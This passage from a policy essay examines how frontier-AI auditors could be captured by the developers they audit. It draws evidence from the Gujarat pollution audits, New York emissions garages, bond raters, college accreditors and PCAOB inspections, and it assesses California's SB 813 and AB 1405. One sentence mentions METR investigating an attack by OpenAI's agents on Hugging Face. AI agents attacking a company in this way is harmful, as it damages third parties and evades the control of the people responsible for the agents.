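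*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, radio equipment and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where claims were costly to verify and where a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI has all three features. The study suggests that governments have seldom left industries with these features to private auditors alone. It didn't assess how well the audits worked, so it doesn't prove that private AI auditors would fail.

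AI disasters are rare, which makes it hard to tell a good auditor from a lucky one. Critics of ACICS could count the former students who defaulted on their loans. Suppose, though, that ten approved AI models each had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks were independent, there would be about a 60 percent chance that none of them caused one, and their auditors would then look reliable. The Omega sprinkler went unchallenged for a similar reason. Sprinklers have to work only when there is a fire, and the Omega's defects came to light only after it failed in two fires. Leaks, fraud and smaller security failures are common enough to count, but an auditor that is good at preventing them may not be good at preventing a catastrophe.

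### The warning that survives

The warning is wrong in its broad form, because an industry's money or involvement doesn't always corrupt its examiners. ACCSC and UL both had industry money and were still useful. Bad AI audits may also have causes other than the industry's influence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which required audits too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

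AI auditors are likely to become lenient if developers can replace them or cut off their access, a favourable report is worth a lot, and nobody with power over the auditor has both a reason to care about wrong approvals and a way to discover them. ACICS and TRUSTe both worked under roughly these conditions, but two failures cannot show how often they lead to leniency.

Customers and insurers may be enough of a check on the ordinary failures of AI products. They are much less likely to be enough for rare disasters that harm strangers, which are the main concern of the new laws on frontier AI. The danger of capture is limited at present because a favourable audit has little value. That limit would disappear if a government made approval a condition of selling a model, or a defence against lawsuits, before any public body could re-examine the auditors' work.

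## Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

A developer that hires its own auditor pays the fee, chooses who gets the work and can dismiss an auditor it dislikes. Critics usually object to the payment, but different parties can hold these three powers. A state could collect the fees and still let each developer choose its auditor, or it could choose the auditor and bill the developer. A developer can also in effect dismiss an evaluator it doesn't pay, for example by refusing METR access to its next model.

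In the audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, companies typically pay the private examiners that audit them, such as laboratories that test children's toys, but not public examiners, such as nursing-home inspectors. Banning these payments would therefore require another source of money for most private auditing.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and must decide whether to report it. If it does, it may lose the client. If it doesn't, someone may find out and punish it. An auditor that cared only about money would be lenient whenever the expected loss of business from a strict report exceeded the chance of detection times the penalty:

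*q* × *V* > *p* × *F*

Here *q* is the added chance of losing the client after a strict report, *V* is the profit the auditor would lose if the client left, and *p* is the chance that someone detects a lenient report. The penalty, *F*, includes fines, a lost licence and lost business from other clients who stop trusting the auditor.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor expects $3 million in future profit from auditing a developer and $2 million from selling it other services. A strict report raises the chance of losing this $5 million by 40 percentage points. A lenient report has a 5 percent chance of being detected, which would cost the auditor $10 million.

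| Safeguard (invented figures) | Expected loss from a strict report | Expected penalty for a lenient report | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | Leniency, by $1.5 million |
| **A common fund pays for audits, but the developer still chooses** | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | Leniency, by $1.5 million |
| **A regulator must approve dismissal, which halves the risk to the audit work** | $1.4 million | $0.5 million | Leniency, by $0.9 million |
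| **The auditor may not sell the developer other services** | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Leniency, by $0.7 million |
| **An outside body assigns the auditor** | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | Leniency, by $0.3 million |
| **The penalty doubles** | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | Leniency, by $1.0 million |
| **Back-checks raise the chance of detection to 25 percent** | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | Strictness, by $0.5 million |

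The common fund makes no difference by itself, because its money still goes to whichever auditor the developer prefers. Having an outside body assign the auditor protects its audit fees, but the developer can still punish a strict report by cancelling the other services it buys from the auditor. If the auditor also could sell nothing else to the developer, it would lose no business over a strict report and would earn $0.5 million more by being strict than by being lenient.

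With other numbers, different safeguards would be enough. The model also leaves out professional pride and auditors who come to share a client's views without calculating anything. It is mainly useful for showing what each safeguard changes. It also suggests that competition among auditors could encourage leniency in two ways. More rivals make it easier for a client to leave, which raises *q*. They may also reduce an auditor's future profits, which lowers *F* because the auditor has less to lose from a ruined reputation.

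### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator required certain plants to have environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In 2009, the regulator asked researchers to help reform the system, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments.

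*Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports the resulting experiment. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a friendly one. A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Soon after the audits, other technicians back-checked a sample of plants by repeating the pollution readings. Auditors whose readings proved accurate could earn a bonus.

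Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from a chimney, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to submit a false reading, and the plants reduced their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 percent. The drop in emissions is especially valuable because more honest reports alone would have done little for the people living nearby.

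Random selection makes it unlikely that the new system received cleaner plants or more cooperative managers. But the researchers tested the changes as a package, so the study can't separate the effects of random assignment, the common pool, the back-checks and the bonus. In the model's terms, assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could lose by being strict, and back-checks raised the chance of detection. Either effect might have been enough, or both might have been necessary, so the Gujarat results don't prove that pooled funding works on its own.

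Local conditions also helped. 3ie, which supported the study, points to a history of court-monitored pollution regulation, active citizens, and wide agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old audits were not working. The regulator approved the changes and had staff on the study team. American AI developers may be less willing to give up their choice of auditor, since no one has yet shown that their audits are as bad as Gujarat's were.

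A chimney is also easier to audit than an AI developer. A second technician can repeat a particulate reading within weeks and compare the two numbers. Judging whether a company's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate doesn't produce a number like this, so an AI back-check would probably have to repeat particular tests and review the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion. The researchers could also compare two large groups because they had hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI.

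### Garages that compete for drivers

Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions systems tested, and they choose which state-licensed private garage does the test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so the fee alone gave garages little reason to cheat. They wanted the repair work. Servicing one popular car, a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, cost its owner more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross margin. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A rule that limited only the test fee would not have addressed the garages' risk of losing repair business.

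Bennett and colleagues found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a garage raised the chance that the garage passed a car by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage, make and model and for the area. That is a small effect, but only about 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass.

Areas with many garages might have had higher pass rates for another reason, such as mechanics learning tricks from one another. The study therefore looked at 442 testing sites that seemed to serve only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars and utility vans. Mechanics at these sites could learn from nearby garages, but the sites did not compete for customers, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched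 garages.

Competition raised pass rates more for cars from 2000 or earlier, on which cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but some of its sensors then show as "not ready" until someone has driven it for a while. The older cars could pass with two sensors not ready, while newer ones were allowed only one. The study includes no direct observation of individual mechanics cheating, but together these comparisons make innocent explanations for the increase hard to believe.

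New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient. They had few regular customers and could not attract more by lowering their prices. A young AI auditing firm that needs its first large client is in much the same position. Brundage and colleagues want many new AI auditors quickly, and although they add that growth must not compromise quality, rapid growth could make lenient audits more common.

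Fixed prices may have made the problem worse. Bennett and colleagues argue that firms that cannot compete on price have more reason to attract customers with illegal favours. If so, a common fund that paid every AI auditor the same fee but let developers choose among them could backfire, because auditors could compete on leniency as well as on speed or expertise.

### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, and later the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the fact that two large agencies made this change at different times. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in July 1974.

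One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. General optimism about the economy would not explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's, since Moody's was rating the same bonds in the same years.

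However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to the better access to private information that an agency gets from a contract with the issuer. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the companies.

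The two studies are compatible, since an agency can learn more from a client and also judge it too favourably. For AI auditing, the second study offers a serious argument for having the client pay, because so much of the important evidence is confidential. But a law could require companies to give auditors access regardless of who pays, as Illinois's does.

The evidence on competition between rating agencies is more divided. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became a poorer guide to bond prices.

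S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, when Fitch's share of an industry was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default equally well where Fitch's share was high, which suggests that Fitch had not simply expanded into industries where defaults were hard to foresee.

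Simple shopping for a better rating is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have reduced the profits the older agencies could expect from a good reputation, giving them less reason to protect it. This would correspond to a fall in *F*.

Later work has weakened the case. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) looked at ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. It found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after another entrant, DBRS, gained share, even though DBRS itself seems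 to have been fairly lenient. Competition between rating agencies therefore has no single, predictable effect. The New York study is better evidence that competition for clients can corrupt an examiner, because it had sites without customers as a comparison.

### What the AI proposals would change

California's SB 813 deals mainly with the terms of payment. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, an independent verification organization may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, the most direct way to buy one. The developer can still give next year's contract to someone else after an unfavourable report, so an auditor whose fee met this rule would remain in the first row of the invented example.

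Regulators may also struggle to determine a reasonable market rate when so few firms can audit a frontier developer. A developer could reward leniency with an inflated fee that does not formally depend on any one report. The law does allow the state agency to be stricter. In setting its criteria, the agency must consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgement, and a designated auditor must report each year on relevant changes in its funding. The agency could use these provisions to restrict the sale of other services, for example.

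The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose include new payment models and contract terms against auditor shopping. The contract terms may matter more, since changing how auditors are paid achieves little if a developer can reject every strict firm.

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed government money or "pooled funding" so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any given developer, according to the extract in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It also suggested money for new organisations that want to become evaluators. The proposal is a welcome concession from a developer, because Anthropic would give up some of its own influence.

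But Anthropic would have each developer "engage" at least one qualified evaluator, which seems to leave the choice with the developer. Pooled funding would still help a little if it covered an evaluator's general running costs, such as staff and equipment, because the evaluator could then better survive losing a client. If the pool paid for each audit instead, an evaluator that no developer chose would get nothing. Anthropic would also let evaluators publish their concerns, except for confidential information, which would make it harder for a developer to replace a critic quietly.

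The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is the only proposal here that takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. It comes closest to the Gujarat reform, with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. However, the fee structure is opt-in, and a developer that can leave the scheme after a harsh report still has a way to dismiss its auditor. The clearinghouse would work better if a law required large developers to take part or if important customers refused to deal with developers outside it.

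METR's work for the public shows that money can matter even to an evaluator that charges no fee. In 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of free model credits from OpenAI.

The credits differ from a $400,000 fee because METR could not pay salaries with them, and Stan reports no sign that they changed its findings. OpenAI also had the evidence, so METR would have needed its cooperation whoever paid for computing. But an investigator that relies on such gifts may have to investigate less when a company gives less, and it may have that in mind when it writes about a generous one. The inquiry also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. If the two had similar blind spots, METR's model might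 have missed what the other did wrong. A shared fund could end the reliance on gifts by buying the credits, and it could also pay for a rival company's model as a check.

| | Who pays | Who chooses | What can still happen to a strict auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat before the reform** | The plant | The plant | The plant hires someone else |
| **Gujarat's experiment** | A common pool | Random assignment | The plant has no direct way to replace it |
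| **California's SB 813** | Usually the developer, at market rates | The developer | The developer hires someone else |
| **Anthropic's proposal** | Government or a pool | Apparently the developer | The developer engages someone else |
| **Federation of American Scientists' proposal** | Developers that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | The developer leaves the scheme |
| **METR's inquiry** | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | METR, if the developer cooperates | The developer withholds access or credits |

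### Cost, expertise and bad matches

Taking these powers away from developers would create other problems. In the letter that the Assembly committee quoted, business groups also complained that AI auditing lacked the resources for complex audits. A common fund would not make the work cheaper, and someone would have to set the fee for each audit. Auditors would hurry if the fee was too low, and a fee that was too high would waste money that a developer negotiating for itself might have saved.

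Audits need not cost large AI developers much relative to their revenue. The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a hypothetical $5 million audit would cost any of them less than 1 percent of that revenue. Getting every developer to pay is harder. If contributions to a shared fund were voluntary, each developer would prefer that its rivals paid, so a compulsory levy would be more reliable.

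A stronger objection is that a purely random draw could easily send a team without the right expertise. Almost any trained technician can measure soot, but a team that is good at testing for cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons or about how a company protects its models from theft. Choosing at random only among auditors qualified for the job would avoid the worst matches. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when no single firm has all the skills. An assigning body could use these too, by drawing a lead auditor and letting it bring in specialists.

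Assigning auditors to developers still helps when few auditors are qualified, though it helps less. Suppose only three firms can do the work and one of them is lenient. If six developers choose their own auditors, all six can hire the lenient firm. If auditors are assigned at random, the lenient firm would audit two of the six on average. Those two audits would still be poor, so assignment cannot replace checking the auditors' quality.

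Developers would also have legitimate reasons to refuse an auditor, such as when it works for a direct rival or has weak protection against hackers. A fair scheme would let the developer object and have the assigning body judge the reasons. If developers could object without giving reasons, they could reject one auditor after another until they got the one they wanted. A new auditor would need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so an assignment lasting several years would probably be more efficient than an annual draw, provided the developer could not end it early.

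People would also have reason to influence whoever assigns the auditors. Authors writing for the Federation of American Scientists warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan pressure. Officials free to choose auditors could send a hostile one to a company that had criticised the government and a lenient one to an ally. Drawing auditors publicly from a published list of qualified firms would leave officials much less room to do this, and a developer that drew a strict auditor would find it harder to claim that it had been singled out for punishment.

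## Separate boards, public members and limits on changing sides

An auditor that doesn't depend on a developer's fees may still have the developer's allies on its board, or staff who hope to work for the developer later. Rules on governance and employment are meant to limit these ties. College accreditors have worked under such rules since 1992, when Congress responded to the abuses exposed in the Senate hearings by requiring accreditors that control access to student aid to be "separate and independent" from trade associations.

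### Separation from the trade association

Shortly before the reform, the business and trade schools' associations had merged into one lobbying group, which also housed their accreditors. Ben Miller's 2019 study for the Center for American Progress, *Bolstering the Public Voice in Accreditation*, lists this merger among the things that exasperated Congress, along with an accreditor that had let a beauty school extend its accreditation to courses in aviation mechanics and air-conditioning repair.

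The federal regulation 34 CFR 602.14, reproduced on FindLaw, defines the separation required between an accreditor and any affiliated association. The association's board or chief executive may not choose the people who make accreditation decisions, and its employees may not be among them. Colleges must pay their dues to the accreditor separately from any dues to the association. The accreditor must set its own budget "with no review by or consultation with any other entity". At least one member of the deciding body, and at least one-seventh of its members, must represent the public. The statute behind the regulation, 20 U.S.C. 1099b, states this share as one public member for each six members of the board.

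The separation had gaps. An accreditor could share staff, equipment and offices with the association if it paid a market price and the arrangement did not compromise its independence. Some accreditors of individual programmes could get a waiver if the Department of Education had recognised them by October 1991. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) still barred an association from choosing the accreditor's decision-makers, but the association's employees could be among them.

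The 1992 rule ended the association's control over ACICS and the trade schools' accreditor, now ACCSC. Both became separate bodies with their own boards and budgets, and the association carried on lobbying without them. But its member schools kept most of their influence, because they still paid the accreditors' fees and their executives could still sit on the accreditors' boards, as many did at ACICS.

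The later failure of ACICS therefore shows that formal separation is not enough. Separation may still have helped, because nobody knows how ACICS would have behaved if a lobbying group had still chosen its council. ACCSC worked under the same rule and was tougher on Corinthian. Congress applied the rule to all accreditors of for-profit schools at once and tightened the limits on loan defaults in the same law, so any later improvement could have come from either change. Comparing accreditors that had waivers with those that didn't would be more informative, although they approve different kinds of courses.

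### Who counts as the public

One-seventh of ACICS's 15-member council, rounded up, was three public members, which left up to 12 seats for the schools. By 2018 ACICS's own criteria required 40 percent of commissioners to be public members. On a council of 15 that would be six, so the schools' representatives could still outvote them nine to six.

The definition of a public member is also loose. Under the Department's rules, a public member may not work for, own, advise or help govern a college that the accreditor has approved or that has applied for its approval. Members of a related trade association and close relatives of anyone in these groups are also ineligible. But these conditions cover only current ties, so a college president can retire and then serve as a public member.

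In January 2019, the 14 main accreditors had 316 commissioners, of whom 69 were public members. Miller judged that 22 of the 69 had backgrounds closer to colleges than to the general public. Most of the 22 had retired from running colleges that their accreditor approved. On a looser count, more than two-thirds of the 31 public members at national accreditors were current or former college administrators, professors or owners. Miller relied on published biographies and his own judgement, but he invited all 14 accreditors to correct his classifications, and 12 replied.

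Congress created the public seats to bring in outsiders, but accreditors lawfully gave some of them to the kind of people who already filled the other seats. At the Southern regional accreditor, two public members ran associations of private colleges in Texas and Tennessee, and both had been registered lobbyists. They qualified because their associations had no affiliation with the accreditor. A recent chair of ACICS had also chaired it in the early 2000s while running a college it approved, and had served as a public member after that earlier term.

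The selection method helps explain this. The heads of member colleges elected the public members of regional accreditors, while sitting commissioners appointed them at five of the seven national accreditors. Either way, people from the colleges largely decided who would represent the public. ACICS also required its public members to have a demonstrated interest in career education, which favoured someone who had spent decades in the business over, for example, an experienced financial auditor.

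Miller's study describes the public members' backgrounds but not their votes, so it can't show whether more independent members would have made stricter decisions. Public members held about a third of the seats at national accreditors and about a sixth at regional ones, yet in GAO's study of sanctions, only the regional accreditors acted more often against schools with weak student outcomes. This is weak evidence against public members, because the figures come from different years and the accreditors approved different kinds of colleges. But it suggests that the number of public seats matters less than who fills them and what information they get.

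Miller proposed requiring public members to have spent at least ten years outside higher education and never to have represented a college on an accreditor's board. The New England accreditor already excluded anyone who had been active as a professional educator in the past ten years, and all five of its public members worked in private industry. So a strict definition can work, at least in a field with plenty of capable outsiders. An AI certifier that copied the looser federal definition could give its public seats to executives who had just retired from AI companies.

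### A stricter separation from 2027

The accreditation rule that the Department of Education finalised in October 2026 keeps the one-seventh share but tightens the separation between accreditors and related associations. Under the August draft, which the final rule left essentially unchanged, an accreditor may not share staff, equipment or technology with a related association, and from July 2028 it may not have offices in the same building as one. It must disclose its ties to such associations on its website and may not ask them for feedback on its standards. The Department also removes its own procedure for granting waivers but keeps any power the statute gives it to grant them.

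Some negotiators objected that separate floors would be enough or that office space was scarce in some places. The Department replied that sharing a building could worsen relationships that were already too close. *Washington Update*, a newsletter from the private college association NAICU, predicts significant disruption for some accreditors, particularly those that approve individual programmes, such as a course in a single profession.

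The Department's main worry here is that a professional association may want an accreditor to demand longer and more expensive training to limit new competitors, which is almost the reverse of what happened at ACICS. Blake (2026), in *How Will Trump’s New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*, reports that policy experts largely agree that trade groups have too much influence over certain accreditors, but disagree about whether the new rule will help. Capture can thus make an examiner too strict as well as too lenient, and established AI companies could similarly benefit from audit requirements that only they can afford.

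ACICS's recusal policy did not cover votes on general rules. A new provision in the draft goes further, barring members of the deciding body from voting on standards that affect a college where they are an officer, director or employee. Read literally, this would keep a college's employee from voting on nearly every general standard, so much will depend on how the Department applies it. The provision might also miss some influence exerted without a vote, since colleges helped ACICS design its placement checks through a working group.

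### People who move between auditors and developers

Rules about boards do little about an individual auditor who wants to work for the company being audited and so has a reason to avoid offending it. An auditor who has just left the company poses a different problem, because they may be examining former colleagues or systems they helped build.

California's AB 1405, the law that creates a registry of AI auditors, originally imposed 12-month limits on changing sides in either direction. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its July 2025 analysis that the limits were meant to prevent collusion. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, keeps a narrower version of one limit and drops the other.

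| | April 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| **From developer to auditor** | No audit of a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | No assigning a person who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for what is under audit |
| **From auditor to developer** | No job with the company for 12 months after the audit | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company during the audit |
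| **Financial and business ties** | No financial interest beyond the audit fee | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| **The auditor's own earlier work** | No specific rule | No auditing of anything the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated |
| **Licensed accountants** | No exemption | Exempt if they follow their profession's rules |
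| **Start** | 2027 | 2029 |

The narrower limit on former employees is reasonable. It applies to individuals, so an audit firm can hire someone from a developer without giving up the contract, as long as that person works on something else for a year. It also excludes only people who were involved in the subject of the audit, since a former payroll manager, for example, poses little risk to an audit of safeguards against biological weapons.

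Dropping the 12-month wait after an audit is a more serious loss. An auditor can now finish a report on Friday and accept a job with the developer on Monday, provided that nobody discussed the job before the audit ended. A developer can influence auditors without discussing jobs, because they will notice if their predecessors tend to get good ones there. A year's wait would make the job less certain and more distant from the report, though auditors could still hope for it.

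The wait would also have limited auditors' later job options, especially in a small field. If there were six frontier developers and an auditor worked on four of them in one year, the April 2025 version would have left only two free to hire that auditor when the work ended. Some specialists might then refuse to become auditors, although applying the rule only to the person who led an audit would reduce this problem.

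The final law is stricter than the earlier version in other ways. The ban on auditors examining their own work would address the danger that auditors hired under the White House accord will help design the controls they later judge. But California's rules start in 2029 and cover only audits connected with state law.

Another provision of AB 1405 may have the opposite effect. For each fault an auditor finds, the report must describe, if appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix it. This advice is useful to the developer, but if the same auditor returns the following year, it may have to judge a control it recommended. The law does not make clear when a recommendation is detailed enough to count as designing the control. The state agency can adopt further professional standards and could use them to clarify this.

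Job discussions and favours are hard for an outsider to detect, so enforcement may depend on reports from the auditor's own staff. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not stop employees from reporting violations to the state or punish them for doing so. Industry groups, including TechNet, opposed the whistleblower rules, arguing that the law already protected such employees. Before the agency removes an auditor from the register, it must give the auditor a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal.

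The exemption for licensed accountants still leaves them subject to state accountancy law and the ethics code of the AICPA, their professional body. Those rules are older and more detailed than California's new ones. However, the AICPA is also AIUC's partner in an AI certification, so California relies partly on independence rules from a body with a commercial interest in AI assurance.

### Consulting work and dependence on one client

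Financial auditing has dealt with these conflicts for longer. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The act also generally requires a firm to wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief recently worked on the company's audit for that firm. But it also created a public board to inspect auditors, so comparing audits from before and after 2002 can't show which of these safeguards worked.

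The New York garages that competed for repair work provide more specific evidence that side business can corrupt an examiner. This evidence supports limits on selling other services to the audited company. It provides little evidence about waiting periods for employees, because the garages wanted to keep customers, not to get jobs with them.

AB 1405 doesn't fully ban such services. An auditor that designed a developer's safety controls can't audit them, but one that sells the developer tax advice may do so unless the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. The size of the contract should matter. A $50,000 contract is unlikely to influence a large firm, while the $2 million of other services in the invented example about leniency could. ISO/IEC 42006 has a clearer ban on consulting, but it covers only AI management systems.

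A cap on the share of revenue that an auditor may earn from one client would be hard to apply in such a small market. If the cap were 15 percent, an auditor would need at least seven clients, even if they all paid equally. A specialist that audited all six of the hypothetical developers and did nothing else would still break the rule. A large accounting firm could easily comply because it has many other lines of business, but it may want to sell some of those other services to the developers. A strict cap could therefore exclude the specialists and leave the work to firms with more conflicts of interest of another kind.

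Disclosing conflicts, as Illinois requires, is cheaper and excludes nobody, but it helps only if readers can act on the information. ProPublica traced where ACICS's commissioners worked, but students at ACICS colleges would have gained little from knowing this, since they had no say in who accredited their college. A list of conflicts is much more useful to a state agency or a large customer that can reject an auditor's report.

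### How strict the rules can be in a small field

Many people who understand frontier AI models learned about them by working for the companies that build them. Excluding all former employees would remove much of the expertise auditors need, so the details of a waiting period matter.

Suppose 100 people are qualified to lead an audit, and 60 of them left one of the six frontier developers within the past year, ten from each. A rule that bars people only from auditing their former employer leaves 90 people eligible to audit each developer, while a rule that bars them from auditing any frontier developer leaves 40. Under the narrower rule, however, someone who has just left one company could audit a rival, and they may be biased against that rival or hold shares in their old employer. Requiring people to sell such shares would solve part of this problem without excluding anyone.

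The length of the waiting period also matters. Miles Brundage of AVERI left OpenAI in October 2024. A 12-month limit would have barred him from auditing OpenAI until October 2025, while a ten-year limit, like the one Miller proposed for public members, would bar him until October 2034. Ten years is far too long for technical auditors in a field that changes this fast.

It is not too long for the board of an audit firm or certifier. Public members don't have to test models themselves, so the shortage of specialists doesn't justify filling their seats with former AI executives. A retired judge or an accident investigator could ask why an auditor changed its findings after a call from the developer, or why it never received the records it had requested. They would need time, training and staff to explain the technical evidence, and someone other than the audited companies would have to appoint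 them.

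## Inspecting the auditors and judging them by results

Limits on fees, board seats and job moves remove some of an auditor's reasons to be lenient, but they don't show whether a particular audit was good. To find out, an overseer can read the auditor's files, send a second team to repeat some of the work, or wait to see what happens to the organisations the auditor approved.

| | What it can detect | What it can miss |
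|---|---|---|
| **Reading the files** | Skipped steps, thin evidence, conclusions that don't follow | Invented evidence, and anything the client hid from the auditor |
| **Repeating a sample of the work (a back-check)** | False or careless findings | Faults that neither team knows how to find, and changes between the two visits |
| **Comparing approvals with later results** | Bad approvals, whatever caused them | Failures that are rare, slow to appear or never reported |

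In Gujarat, a review of the files would probably have missed many of the false pollution readings, because an invented number looks the same on paper as a measured one.

### Reading financial auditors' files

Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's work. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a public board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through an annual fee, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

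The inspectors examine how an auditor did its work, but they don't audit the company again. Their most serious finding, called Part I.A, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

Several studies have tested whether these inspections help. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) took advantage of inspections reaching different audit firms at different times. It measured how much a company's share price moved around an earnings announcement, relative to how surprising the news was, on the theory that investors react more to figures they trust. After inspections began, these reactions grew by almost 20 percent compared with those for foreign companies whose auditors the board did not yet inspect.

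Other parts of the 2002 law are a less likely cause of the increase, because the board took three years to reach all the small audit firms, and reactions also grew among those firms' clients as each group came under inspection. If companies were simply recovering from the Enron scandal, the increase would probably have been concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, but it was not. The study's main weakness is that it measures investors' trust, which even an ineffective inspector might raise. Two of its three authors had held research or advisory posts at the board, which did not fund the study.

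*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) came closer to measuring the audits themselves. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, even when their clients had shares listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before inspections began, which makes it less likely that those open to inspection were simply better to begin with.

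The benefits seem to have spread beyond the audits that the board oversees. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, examined companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the board. An auditor's first inspection improved its audits of these companies more than the threat of inspection did.

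*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) found results consistent with auditors fixing the faults that inspectors pointed out. According to the study, inspections might not have had this effect, because inspectors don't choose audits at random, so the faults they find may not be typical, and because an auditor that becomes stricter is more likely to lose the client. None of these studies could assign inspections at random, but they used different comparisons and all found evidence that inspection helps. They don't show how good the audits became.

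### A sudden improvement in 2025

The board's latest results for the six largest firms, published in August 2026, looked remarkably good. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte** | 21% | 14% | 5% |
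| **EY** | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| **KPMG** | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| **PwC** | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **BDO** | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| **Grant Thornton** | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these figures do not represent all of a firm's work. A falling rate could mean either that the audits improved or that the inspectors became more lenient.

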